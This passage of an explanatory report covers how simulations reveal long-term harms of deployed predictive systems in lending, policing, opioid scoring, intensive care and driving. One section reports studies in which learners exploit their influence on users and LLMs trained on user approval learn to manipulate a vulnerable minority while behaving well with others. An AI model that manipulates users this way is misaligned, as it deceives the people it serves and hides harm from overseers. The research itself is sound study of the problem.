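| Causal loop diagram | People who know the problem | The strength and speed of each loop |
| Stock-and-flow model | Rates and delays, either measured or varied | Differences between people |
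| Agent-based model | Rules, costs and contacts for each kind of person | Behaviour outside the rules |
| RecSim | Assumed distributions of users and items, and a choice model | Real users who don't fit the assumptions |
| Preferences learned from logs | Records of what people saw and chose under varied systems | Influence between people and reactions to unfamiliar systems |
| People simulated by language models | Descriptions of people and a readable version of the system | How common each reaction is |
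| Bots on real code | Safe access to the company's software, and rules or rewards for the bots | Events outside that software and slow changes |

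## What have simulations found that static tests missed?

Simulations of lending, policing, opioid prescription and intensive care have all produced systems that look acceptable at first but get worse because of their own decisions. Much of this work builds on a lending model that covers a single round.

### A fair lending rule that lowers credit scores

Liu and colleagues asked how a fairness rule would change a group's average credit score. They compared three banks:

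- One simply maximises profit.
- One maximises profit under demographic parity, so it has to approve the same share of each group.
- One maximises profit under equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay.

The simulation used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 for two groups, Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers. A borrower gained 75 points for repaying and lost 150 for defaulting, so a loan raised the expected score of anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. If a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, the bank needed an 80% chance of repayment to break even.

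If a profit-maximising bank's break-even point is stricter than the borrower's, the bank refuses some people whom a loan would help, but it doesn't lend to anyone whose score it should expect to fall. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank can't lower a group's average score.

A fairness rule can push the bank past that point. Suppose a group has 1,000 applicants:

| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Expected score change from a loan |
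|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | +52.5 |
| 75% | 200 | +18.75 |
| 50% | 600 | −37.5 |

The profit-maximising bank lends to the top 200, which raises the group's average by 10.5 points. Lending to the top 400 would raise it by 14.25 points, the maximum. Beyond 400, each extra loan reduces the gain, and the average ends up below its starting level once the bank approves more than 78% of the group. If the bank approves 85% of a richer group and must approve the same share of this one, this group's average falls by 2.6 points. The bank would still pass a static test for demographic parity, because it approves both groups at the same rate.

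The bank may accept such losses if the poorer group is small, because making some bad loans there costs less than turning away good customers in the larger group. In the simulation, Black borrowers made up 18% of the population. Demographic parity lowered their average score when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times that profit, because the bank then lent more cautiously. Equal opportunity didn't lower the score in either case, although Liu and colleagues prove that it can in others.

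A fairness rule can help when a bank underestimates how many people in a group would repay, because making the bank lend more to that group can correct the mistake. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen (2018) proposed requiring demographic parity in a temporary labour market to reach a fair long-run outcome in the permanent one. The effect of a rule depends on how the environment responds, which a test of approval rates doesn't measure.

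### A hundred rounds of lending

Google researchers built a set of simulation components to study longer periods. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the software and the results D'Amour and colleagues obtained with it in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). In the lending simulation, each step is one loan decision, followed by any change in the applicant's score.

Over 100 simulated steps, the equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank would. That group's scores fell further, and the credit gap grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. In Liu and colleagues' single round, the two banks affected Black borrowers' scores about equally.

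The disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans from the equal-opportunity bank. Srinivasan notes that one could call that bank better or worse for the group, depending on whether one counts loans or credit scores. A simulation can show both results, but someone has to decide which matters more.

The researchers also found that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity at every step and violate it over the whole period. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. With invented numbers, the loans to people who would repay might look like this:

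| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 860 of 1,000 (86%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |

The bank treats the groups equally each year, but most of group 2's good applicants came in the year when it was strict. Annual tests would miss the resulting difference of 32 percentage points between the groups.

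A fairness measure can also improve because people stop applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. Suppose a bank approves 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from another. If 30 of the refused applicants in the first group stop applying and the bank still approves 40, that group's approval rate rises from 40% to 57%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 3.

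Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, set two separate fairness requirements. Short-term fairness means equal treatment of the people who take part at a given time. Long-term fairness means reaching a state in which the groups have the same distribution of features, such as credit scores. They train a policy for both requirements in a simulation, and report that it balances them with the system's other goals in three case studies. But they evaluate the policy with the same dynamics they trained it on, so the results don't show what it would do if borrowers responded differently.

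Later simulations include several decision-makers. *MAFE* (2025) gives the example of a health-care system that treats patients equally at diagnosis but still produces unequal outcomes, because some patients face barriers to follow-up care. A test of the diagnosis step alone would miss those unequal outcomes.

### How FairSense measures long-term unfairness

The lending studies compared a few policies. Yining She and colleagues built FairSense to compare hundreds of combinations of settings, called configurations, and find which settings matter most. The tool is meant for the design stage, before anyone has built the system, and targets models trained on tables of labelled data.

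For each configuration, FairSense runs the loop repeatedly with new random draws, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and records a trace each time. It then gives every trace a score. If F(sᵢ) is the unfairness at step i, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, the two main scores for a trace of k steps are:

- average increase = (F(s₁) + … + F(sₖ))/k − F(s₁)
- maximum increase = the largest F(sᵢ) − F(s₁)

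For example, suppose the gap over five months is 1, 2, 9, 2 and 1 percentage points. Compared with the first month, the gap is 2 points higher on average and 8 points higher at its peak. A developer who tested only in the first and last months would find no change.

Both scores subtract the starting value, so they measure only how much a system's unfairness increases. A bank whose gap stays at 30 points scores zero, while one whose gap rises from 2 to 6 points has a maximum increase of 4.

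FairSense stops running a configuration when it knows the average score precisely enough. If n traces have an average score x̄ and a standard deviation s, it stops when

1.96s / (x̄√n) < 0.05

which means that the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is less than 5% of the average. If s were half of x̄, this would take 385 traces. The lending study needed only about nine per configuration, so repeated runs of the same configuration must usually have given very similar scores.

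### What the three case studies found

The lending study had 768 configurations, which combined two types of bank, eight ratios of default cost to profit, four gains for repayment, four penalties for default and three versions of the shift function. The other two studies had 168 and 105 configurations.

| | Lending | Opioid scoring | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
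| What the unfairness measure compares | Approval rates of Black and White applicants | Average risk scores of men and women | Predicted crime hotspots in different districts |
| Change from first step to last | Average increase of 3.2% | From 0.253% to 2.859% | From 0.739% to 21.522% |
| Most influential setting | Type of bank | Type of prediction model | Share of incidents police discover outside hotspots |
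| Share of variation it explains | 77% | 97% | 69% |

About 45% of the lending configurations had an average increase of more than 5%, and about 17% had an average increase of at least 10%. The gap grew elevenfold in opioid scoring, from a level that few static tests would flag, and 29-fold in policing.

She and colleagues used their regression to calculate how much of the variation in the maximum increase in unfairness each setting or pair of settings explained. In the lending simulations, 5 of the 15 settings and pairs explained at least 1%, the threshold they set for having an impact. Unfairness increased less with the profit-maximising bank than with the equal-opportunity bank, as in the simulations with ML-fairness-gym. The score subtracts the starting gap, so the profit-maximising bank didn't necessarily have the smaller gap.

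Default costs also explained about 9% of the variation on their own and another 9% in combination with the type of bank. Unfairness grew less when defaults cost the bank more and it lent cautiously. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that demographic parity did not harm scores at the higher cost.

In opioid scoring, the only setting that had an effect was the choice of model. The gap grew more with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, than with a neural network. The level of risk at which a doctor reacts wasn't among the five most influential terms, though it might seem a natural thing to adjust. A team that chose its model by held-out accuracy would have made the most important decision without checking its long-term effect.

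In simulated policing, unfairness grew less when police discovered more of the incidents outside the predicted hotspots. A higher discovery rate inside the hotspots made unfairness grow more, but explained only about 5% of the variation. Results from the urn model had already suggested that observations from quieter districts are valuable.

These percentages depend partly on the ranges the researchers chose, which spanned 30 percentage points for discovery outside hotspots and 20 for discovery inside them. Discovery outside hotspots explains 15 times as much variation as discovery inside them, but its effect per percentage point, calculated from the regression, is only about 2.7 times as large. The two ratios differ partly because its range was wider and partly because variation grows with the square of an effect. An important setting can look harmless if a developer tests it over too narrow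 a range.

She and colleagues also looked for conflicts between fairness and usefulness. In policing, spreading patrols more evenly meant discovering fewer incidents, and the last small gain in fairness came with a large drop in discoveries. In lending, one configuration achieved both good profit and a small approval gap, but keeping the credit-score gap small conflicted with profit. They found no significant conflicts in opioid scoring.

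### Running fewer simulations

FairSense can skip most configurations by using a covering array, a test set that includes every pair of values from any two settings. In the policing simulation, the two settings with the most values have seven and five, so a covering array needs at least 35 configurations. The table compares runs on these smaller sets with runs on all configurations. The last column, calculated from the reported rank correlations, gives the share of pairs of effects that have the same order in both runs.

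| Case study | Smaller set | Time | All configurations | Time | Pairs of effects in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 33 | 6 minutes | 768 | 2.3 hours | 89% |
| Opioid scoring | 28 | 39 minutes | 168 | 3.9 hours | 81% |
| Policing | 35 | 39.5 hours | 105 | 118.6 hours | 100% |

For lending, 135 configurations that covered every combination of three values took 24 minutes and gave a regression almost as good as the full one. The smaller sets save a lot of time when a system has many settings, but help less when there are few settings and each run is slow, as in policing.

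### No check against the real world

She and her colleagues say they did not validate their simulations against the real world. That would require running each system under every configuration on real people, which they call extremely challenging and "ethically questionable". They know of no existing data that could replace such an experiment.

The researchers compared their results with earlier analyses. The lending results agree with Liu and colleagues' theory, and the policing results agree with the urn model. The agreement on lending is weak evidence about real lending, because the lending studies use the same dataset and similar assumptions and so could share mistakes. For opioid scoring, the researchers knew of no earlier study of long-term fairness to compare with.

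Their main reply is that a developer can use even an inaccurate environment model to rank the unknown numbers by how much they affect the result, and so know which to study before launch and monitor afterwards.

This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but not of the predicted amounts. Telling a police department to expect unfairness of 21.5% would be risky. The ranking also holds only if the true values lie within the tested ranges and the model includes the reactions that matter. If refused applicants give up, as in Dankloff and colleagues' simulation, that may matter more than anything on the developer's list.

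### Hospital models that spoil their own data

In medicine, a successful prediction can damage the data for the next model. Suppose 100 intensive-care patients have a warning sign, and 40 of them would die with ordinary care. A model predicts a 40% risk and alerts the doctors, whose extra treatment saves half of those 40. The hospital's records then show only 20 deaths among the 100 patients.

If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will predict a risk of 20%. That is below the alert threshold of 30%, so the doctors no longer get a warning, and 40 of the next 100 patients die. Retraining on those patients' records restores the alert, and the cycle starts again. This is a balancing loop that overshoots. A held-out test would not reveal the problem, because the 20% prediction is correct for the records from the period when doctors were responding to the alert.

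In 2023, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated effects of this kind. They used 130,000 critical-care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. One model predicted death and another predicted acute kidney injury. I.M. Matters (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

- When the hospital used the mortality model and then retrained it once, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
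- When the hospital used the kidney model first and then created a mortality model, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- When the hospital introduced both models together, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly does not flag. If a mortality model correctly does not flag 800 of 1,000 survivors and then loses a quarter of its specificity, that number falls to 600 and false alarms double from 200 to 400.

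The second and third scenarios involve hidden feedback loops between two systems. Doctors who act on a kidney warning may also prevent a death, which changes the data for the mortality model. Two teams could each test their own model properly and still miss the interaction.

HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that no updating method preserved the models' performance in every case. The admissions were real, but the researchers simulated the use of the models, so the size of the performance losses depends on how they assumed doctors would respond. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a prediction affected. Leaving those patients out of the next training set would remove many of the high-risk cases that are most important for training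 the model.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes these loops as an under-recognised threat to clinical validity.

### Does a learner exploit its influence?

The hospital model damages its data by accident. Krueger and colleagues asked whether a program might learn to exploit its influence on its own inputs because doing so improves its score.

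One small test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, with the program playing against its future self. At each step it either cooperates or defects. Defecting increases its current reward, while cooperating increases its reward at the next step. For example, the program might get 1 point whenever it defects and 2 points whenever it cooperated at the previous step. Always cooperating would then earn 2 points per step, compared with 1 for always defecting.

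The designers train the program to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation is a failure here because it means the program has learned to give up reward now to improve its later inputs. A recommender would fail in the same way if it showed people less suitable articles today to make their tastes easier to predict tomorrow.

Some programs failed because of population-based training, in which developers train several copies of a program and regularly replace the worst performers with copies of the best. Copies that happen to cooperate collect more reward between replacements, so they survive, even though nobody asked for long-term planning. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, also failed in some cases without this competition between copies.

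Krueger and colleagues found a remedy called context swapping. They kept several copies of the environment and moved the programs between them, so a program usually didn't benefit from its own earlier actions. Both kinds of program then passed the test. The operator of a recommender could similarly move different learners between groups of users. Swapping would remove less of the incentive to change users if the learners all changed them in the same way, because each would then benefit from the others' changes.

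In a simulation of content recommendation, strong versions of the outer training improved the program's performance by changing the users. A developer who saw only the rising accuracy would probably take it for progress.

Carroll and colleagues later developed their method for estimating how a recommender shifts users' preferences, which lets developers check for such shifts before release. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hide most of this manipulation. The simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real people, so the experiments show that such training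 can produce this behaviour, but not how often it will.

### How many clean traces are enough?

Nine traces can be enough to estimate an average, but they provide little information about rare failures. If one trace in 100 ends badly, there is a 91% chance that none of the nine will.

Suppose a developer runs n independent traces and none violates the specification. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

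n = 3/p

so the developer needs about 3,000 clean traces to conclude, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one trace in 1,000 fails. For a limit of one in a million, it takes about 3 million. If one of the 3,000 traces does fail, the developer can claim only a rate below about one in 630.

At the speeds She and colleagues report, 3,000 traces would take about an hour for one lending configuration and more than six days for one policing configuration. Testing all 105 policing configurations this thoroughly would take almost two years on the same equipment. The developer can't simply pool traces from different configurations, because a failure may be common in one and absent from the rest.

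The result also covers only the period the traces span. If an approval gap takes 25 months to reach its limit and every trace lasts two years, all 3,000 will pass, and so will any additional two-year traces. The result also applies only to what the simulator includes, so if it leaves out brokers who coach applicants, more runs won't reveal what they do.

### Searching for rare failures

Random sampling spends most of its time on ordinary traces. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for bad ones. It works like this:

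1. A search program takes control of the simulator's random events, such as which employers close.
2. It runs a trace with the events it has chosen.
3. It gives the trace a score. A violation earns a large bonus, and a trace without one loses points according to how far it stayed from a violation. The program also adds the logarithm of each event's probability, so unlikely events cost more.
4. It uses the scores to choose events for the next trace, often with reinforcement learning.

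The search therefore looks for the most likely way to fail. Suppose a bank breaks its fairness requirement if a large employer lays off workers in three successive quarters, each with a probability of 5%. The probability of all three is one in 8,000. The bank also breaks the requirement if a credit bureau makes a serious error in two successive quarters, each with a probability of 0.1%, or one in a million for both. These probabilities contribute −9.0 and −13.8 to the scores, so the layoffs score higher. Random sampling would need about 24,000 traces for a 95% chance of producing this run of layoffs at least once.

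The developer gets a specific trace and can see at which step a different decision by the bank would have prevented the failure. But one trace doesn't give the total risk, because thousands of individually unlikely traces can together make failure likely. A search that finds nothing may also have missed failures that exist, especially in a model with thousands of people who each have their own random events.

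The search also relies on the probabilities in the environment model. The figure of one in 8,000 assumes that layoffs in one quarter don't change the chance of layoffs in the next. If each round of layoffs makes another one 50% likely, the same trace has a probability of one in 80.

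## How far ahead can a simulation be trusted?

A simulation applies its shift function at every step, so an error in that function can affect the trace every time. A lending simulation that is nearly right about next month can therefore be badly wrong about the year after next. How quickly it goes wrong depends on the kind of feedback in the loop and on whether people keep behaving as they did in the data.

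### How small errors add up

Imagine running a simulation alongside reality, from the same starting state and with the same luck wherever possible. At each step, there is a chance of at most ε that the two part ways. The chance that they are still together after H steps is at least (1 − ε)ᴴ, and while they are together, whatever happens in one also happens in the other. The probability of any outcome can therefore differ between them by at most

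1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ

If ε is 1%, this limit is about 10% after 10 steps, 30% after 36 and 63% after 100. If a bank simulates three years of monthly lending and finds a 5% risk of breaking its fairness requirement, it can only conclude that the real risk is below about 35%.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives this limit by tracking how much the real and simulated probability distributions overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap. An older argument instead adds ε to the maximum difference between the distributions at every step, so for ε = 1% it eventually allows a difference of more than 100%, which is impossible.

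There is an example that reaches this limit, so it cannot be lowered without further assumptions. In a lending version of the example, real borrowers never lose access to credit, but the simulation gives each of them a 1% chance per month of losing it permanently. After 100 months, a simulated borrower has a 63% chance of having lost access, when the real chance is zero.

The limit on how far ahead a simulation can be trusted quickly becomes useless if it has to hold for everyone in a population. If a simulation has a 1% chance of being wrong about each of 1,000 independent applicants in the first month, it will almost certainly be wrong about at least one of them. The average score may still be accurate, because errors about individuals can cancel out.

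### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, developers usually want to predict a total reward, not the probability of one event. Kearns and Singh's 2002 simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the error in that prediction. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so the total depends mostly on the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, known as the effective horizon.

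If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and only the shift function is wrong, the original lemma limits the error to

γε/(1 − γ)²

and Lobel and Parr reduce this to

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With ε = 1%, the two formulas give:

| Effective horizon | Largest possible total | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 50 |
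| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The original limit grows with roughly the square of the effective horizon. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this is why some researchers run a learned environment model for fewer than ten steps at a time. Lobel and Parr's limit never exceeds the largest possible total, but over 1,000 steps it still allows an error of 91%. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how developers train the model, because a better proof can't remove the effect of the horizon.

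*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with the average error over the situations that arise when the policy runs in the simulation. A model can then be wrong about rare situations without much harm. But a different policy will lead to different situations, so a model accurate enough to test one lending policy may not be accurate enough for another.

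### Feedback can shrink or enlarge an error

These limits describe the worst case. They treat any difference between simulation and reality as a complete miss, even an average credit score of 650 instead of 651, and assume the two may never converge again. In practice, the size of the error matters, and this size depends on the feedback.

Suppose that every month a simulation adds an error of one credit-score point, always in the same direction, and the loop multiplies the existing error by a fixed factor. The table shows the total error in points.

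| Months | Balancing feedback (factor 0.9) | No feedback (factor 1) | Reinforcing feedback (factor 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 20 | 57 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 30 | 164 |

With balancing feedback, the error never exceeds 10 points, even after a century. The simulated average is wrong every month, so the limit based on ε isn't useful, but the simulation may still be good enough for most decisions.

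Reinforcing feedback can also magnify an error in an input. In the opioid model, if the modeller sets the strength of patients' reactions, h, to 4 when the true value is 6, the predicted risk score is wrong by four points after one month and by 477 points after 40 months.

A developer can look for feedback by starting two simulated runs from slightly different states, with the same random events, and checking whether they converge. But this test shows only the feedback the modeller included.

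### People respond to the policy itself

The calculations above treat ε as fixed, but it can jump when an institution changes its policy, because people adapt to policies as well as to individual decisions.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that the models governments used to compare policies could be wrong about new policies, because they were based on how people had behaved under old ones. For example, a model might use past records to estimate how much of an extra dollar households spend. If most past tax cuts were permanent, the records may show households spending nearly all of the extra money. If the government then tries a temporary cut, households may save the money instead, and the model's prediction will be wrong even though it fitted the past well.

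The same can happen to a lender. Suppose that in its records, applicants with two credit cards repaid 90% of the time and those with one repaid 80% of the time. The lender starts to favour applicants with two cards, so some people with one card open a second just to get the loan. These newcomers still repay 80% of the time. If they make up half of the applicants with two cards, that group now repays 85% of the time, but a simulator fitted to the old records predicts 90%.

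Economists often respond to the critique by modelling what people want and what their options cost, then working out how they would behave under each policy. The simulation in which applicants paid $4 per point to raise their scores uses this approach. The approach works only if people's goals stay the same when the policy changes. A recommender can change its users' tastes, as in the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, so even a model of preferences may become inaccurate.

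### What old logs can't reveal

Developers often want to use records from an old policy to estimate how a new one would have done. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma for this case. Its error bound has one term for mistakes in the learned model and another for the difference between the two policies.

A lender's logs show repayment only for the applicants it approved, so a simulation has to extrapolate from those applicants to the ones the lender refused. The logs also can't show how applicants would react to an offer the lender has never made, such as a smaller loan after a refusal.

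When the old policy made some random choices, developers can avoid a simulator by reweighting the logs. Each trace receives a weight equal to

(probability of its decisions under the new policy) / (probability of its decisions under the old policy)

and the weighted average outcome estimates what the new policy would have achieved. Suppose the old bank approved applicants at random half of the time, and the new policy would approve 80%. Each approval multiplies a trace's weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

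Over many steps, these factors make a few traces extremely heavy and the rest almost weightless. In this example, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.36 per step, which reduces the amount of useful data by about the same factor. With 10,000 traces, the estimate is about as reliable as one from:

- 460 traces of the new policy after 10 decisions
- 21 traces after 20 decisions
- one trace after 30 decisions.

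*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) mentions this high variance as a known problem in complex settings. The formula also divides by zero if the old policy never made a certain decision. And the method assumes that people react to a loan or a refusal in the same way under either policy, which is the assumption Lucas questioned. Reweighting the old lender's logs would not reveal that people will open second cards.

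### Driving tests with and without reactions

Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence on how well simpler tests can replace closed-loop tests. In a replay test, the planner, the program that chooses the car's path, receives a recorded scene and proposes the next few seconds of driving. The other vehicles usually follow their recorded paths, whatever the planner does. In a responsive simulator, the car carries out its plan, other vehicles can react, and the planner must plan again from the resulting situation.

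The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several reasons why replay tests and responsive simulators give different results. The first is induced shift, which means that a responsive simulator tests the planner in situations the planner itself has caused, whereas a replay test uses situations that a human driver got into.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores from NAVSIM, a replay benchmark, with scores from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in a responsive simulator. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared several tests with nuPlan, another simulator. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect match.

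| Test without a full closed loop | Planners | Correlation with the responsive simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path (Wang and colleagues) | 7 | −0.36, not statistically significant |
| NAVSIM score for safety and progress (Wang and colleagues) | 8 | 0.90 |
| Safety and progress over one planned path (Cao and colleagues) | 83 | 0.83 |
| The same, followed by a second test from nearby positions (Cao and colleagues) | 83 | 0.89 |

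For the second test in the last row, Cao and colleagues generated camera views from positions near the end of the human driver's path. They gave more weight to the views closest to where the planner would have ended up. This makes it possible to check whether the planner can recover from its own small errors without having to run a full simulation.

The NAVSIM score put 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order as the simulator. With only eight planners, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5. Simulator scores can also vary by about five points between runs of the same planner.

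The planner SafeDrive came third of eight in replay but fifth in the simulator, although it had the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues think it drives too cautiously and loses points for being slow. This explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the scoring rules behind these results count slow driving separately. They are right, though, that a car driving slightly too slowly loses little in a four-second test, but on a longer route may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. They call this a snowball effect and present it only as a possible cause.

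*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that its replay scores agreed better with the simulator when the simulated drive lasted four seconds instead of 15. Making the other vehicles react had little effect on the agreement. Those vehicles followed simple rules, so the result doesn't show that real drivers' reactions are unimportant.

Responsive simulators have errors of their own. *DriveE2E* (2025) warns that models of reacting traffic can be unstable or unrealistic, and keeps the other vehicles on their recorded paths. *nuPlan-R* (2025) instead trains programs to act as the other drivers, and presents this as a more reliable test of how planners interact with traffic. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through road works, notes that replay sets the car's progress along the route in advance, so it can't show a planner giving up progress for safety.

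Aich and colleagues, however, found on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres that scores on recorded data predicted driving performance even less well than earlier studies had reported. Giving more weight to errors in situations where the planner was unsure improved the correlation by more than 13%. The improvement was larger with a small radio-controlled car on a real road.

Most of these correlations are between one artificial test and another. *Cam2Sim* (2026) instead compares simulation with real driving, using the same driving system in the real world, in an ordinary simulator and in one with photorealistic images. The system never completed the scenario in the ordinary simulator but completed every run in the photorealistic one. These preliminary results show that a system can fail in a simulator because of how the images look, even if the physics is right.

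### Simulated people compared with real ones

Language models can play applicants or website users convincingly but inaccurately. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact with one another. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people whether the behaviour seemed believable, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. In some, one language model judged another's output.

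More objective comparisons often find differences. Simulated conversations tend to be longer, more polite and more articulate than real ones. One of the studies reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, where early likes or dislikes influence later votes, but found it stronger among the simulated users than among people. A developer who used those agents to test a ranking system would overestimate how strongly early votes reinforce themselves.

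Simulated people also tend to be too similar. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a 2026 review in which most studies that examined variation found less of it among simulated people than in real populations. It also reports that results can change with the wording of the prompt and the version of the language model.

A simulation whose patients vary too little can hide harm even if their average is right. In the opioid model, a patient's score climbs to the maximum if h, the strength of the patient's reaction, is above 5. Suppose h is spread evenly from 1 to 7 among real patients. The average is then 4, and a third of the patients will reach the maximum. If language models play the patients and h is always between 3.5 and 4.5, the average can still be 4, but no patient will reach the maximum.

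Some developers compare their agents with data about real people. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes AgentSociety, a platform whose evaluation uses the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Matching survey answers is a better test than seeming believable, but it doesn't show how people would react to a refused loan. Larooij and Törnberg describe another study, in which researchers gave agents part of a real customer's Amazon purchase history and tested whether the agents could predict the rest. This test is closer to what a recommender's developer needs, although the customers made those purchases under Amazon's existing system.

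### What validation can still do

Larooij and Törnberg judge a simulation by its operational validity, meaning whether it is accurate enough for its intended purpose. For example, a lender that wants to know how refusals affect later applications should compare simulated and real applications after a refusal. Showing that simulated applicants write realistic emails would help little with that question.

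One way to test a simulator is to check whether it reproduces a past episode. Episodes in which the policy changed are the most informative, because they show how people adapted. A bank that raised its threshold in 2022 could fit the simulator to earlier records and see whether it predicts what applicants did next. This test is harder when a language model simulates the people, because the model's training data may describe the episode. Larooij and Törnberg warn that the model may then repeat published findings instead of producing them from the agents' interactions.

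Matching the past also doesn't identify the cause, because different rules of behaviour can produce the same overall pattern. Suppose a bank's approval gap starts at 2 percentage points. In one model it grows by 0.2 points a month, and in a rival model it grows by 7% a month.

| Month | Steady growth | Growth of 7% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 24 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| 36 | 9.2 | 22.8 |

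If the bank can measure the gap only to within two points, a year of data isn't enough to tell which model is more accurate, because their predictions first differ by more than two points in month 21. Until then, the bank can justify only a range of 9 to 23 points as its forecast for month 36, and even that assumes that one of the two models is right.

Testing a simulation's predictions against a later period is most useful when that period is as long as the forecast. Accurate predictions for the next month are weak evidence that predictions for the next three years will be accurate. But ten years of records contain only three separate three-year periods, and the economy may have been different in each.

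Reporting a range also requires repeated runs, which cost more with language models. Larooij and Törnberg consider 100 agents that each have 10 short interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 model calls. One run would cost about $5 at the cheapest OpenAI prices in June 2025. The 3,000 clean traces needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would therefore cost about $15,000. Agents with long memories would cost much more.

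### Useful rankings or false confidence?

The driving results give some support to She and colleagues' argument that an inaccurate environment model can still produce a useful ranking. NAVSIM doesn't model other drivers' reactions, yet it ranks planners in nearly the same order as a simulator that does. But it covers only a few seconds of driving, and the ranking became less reliable when the simulated drive was longer. FairSense ranks settings over much longer periods and has not been validated in the real world.

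Critics of social simulation worry that a detailed model can look like evidence when it consists mostly of assumptions. Larooij and Törnberg counted subjective checks and found that researchers often accept a simulation because it seems plausible, but their count doesn't measure how often the results are wrong. *Cam2Sim* gives a clearer example of how a simulator can mislead, because a developer who trusted the ordinary simulator would have rejected a system that could complete the real drive. The opposite mistake, approving a system that fails in reality, would be more dangerous.

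There is more reason to trust a simulation's ranking of options than its exact forecasts, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. The order can still reverse if an error affects one option more than another. A lender can check for this by running the simulation under rival rules for how people react, as in the opioid model. If the same design choice ranks first each time, the result is less likely to depend on one modeller's assumptions.

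## How is a deployed system monitored and tested again as it changes?

Once a system is in use, people's responses to it begin to appear in the data, so its operator no longer has to guess what they will be. The operator still has to separate those responses from everything else that changes, and must do so before any damage becomes permanent.

### Detecting feedback with random noise

A search engine might train a classifier to recognise results that suit people looking for news. In the old data, such results get many clicks, so the classifier learns to associate clicks with news. If the engine then features the results the classifier picks, they get more clicks, which raises the classifier's next prediction for them. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) uses this example to introduce a method for detecting feedback without knowing which path it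 takes through a large system.

One definition of feedback is the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published the current one. Nobody can observe what the model would have predicted in that case. Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's doesn't help much, because a news page will probably still be a news page tomorrow, with or without the classifier. Switching the classifier off for a while would help, but other programs may depend on its output.

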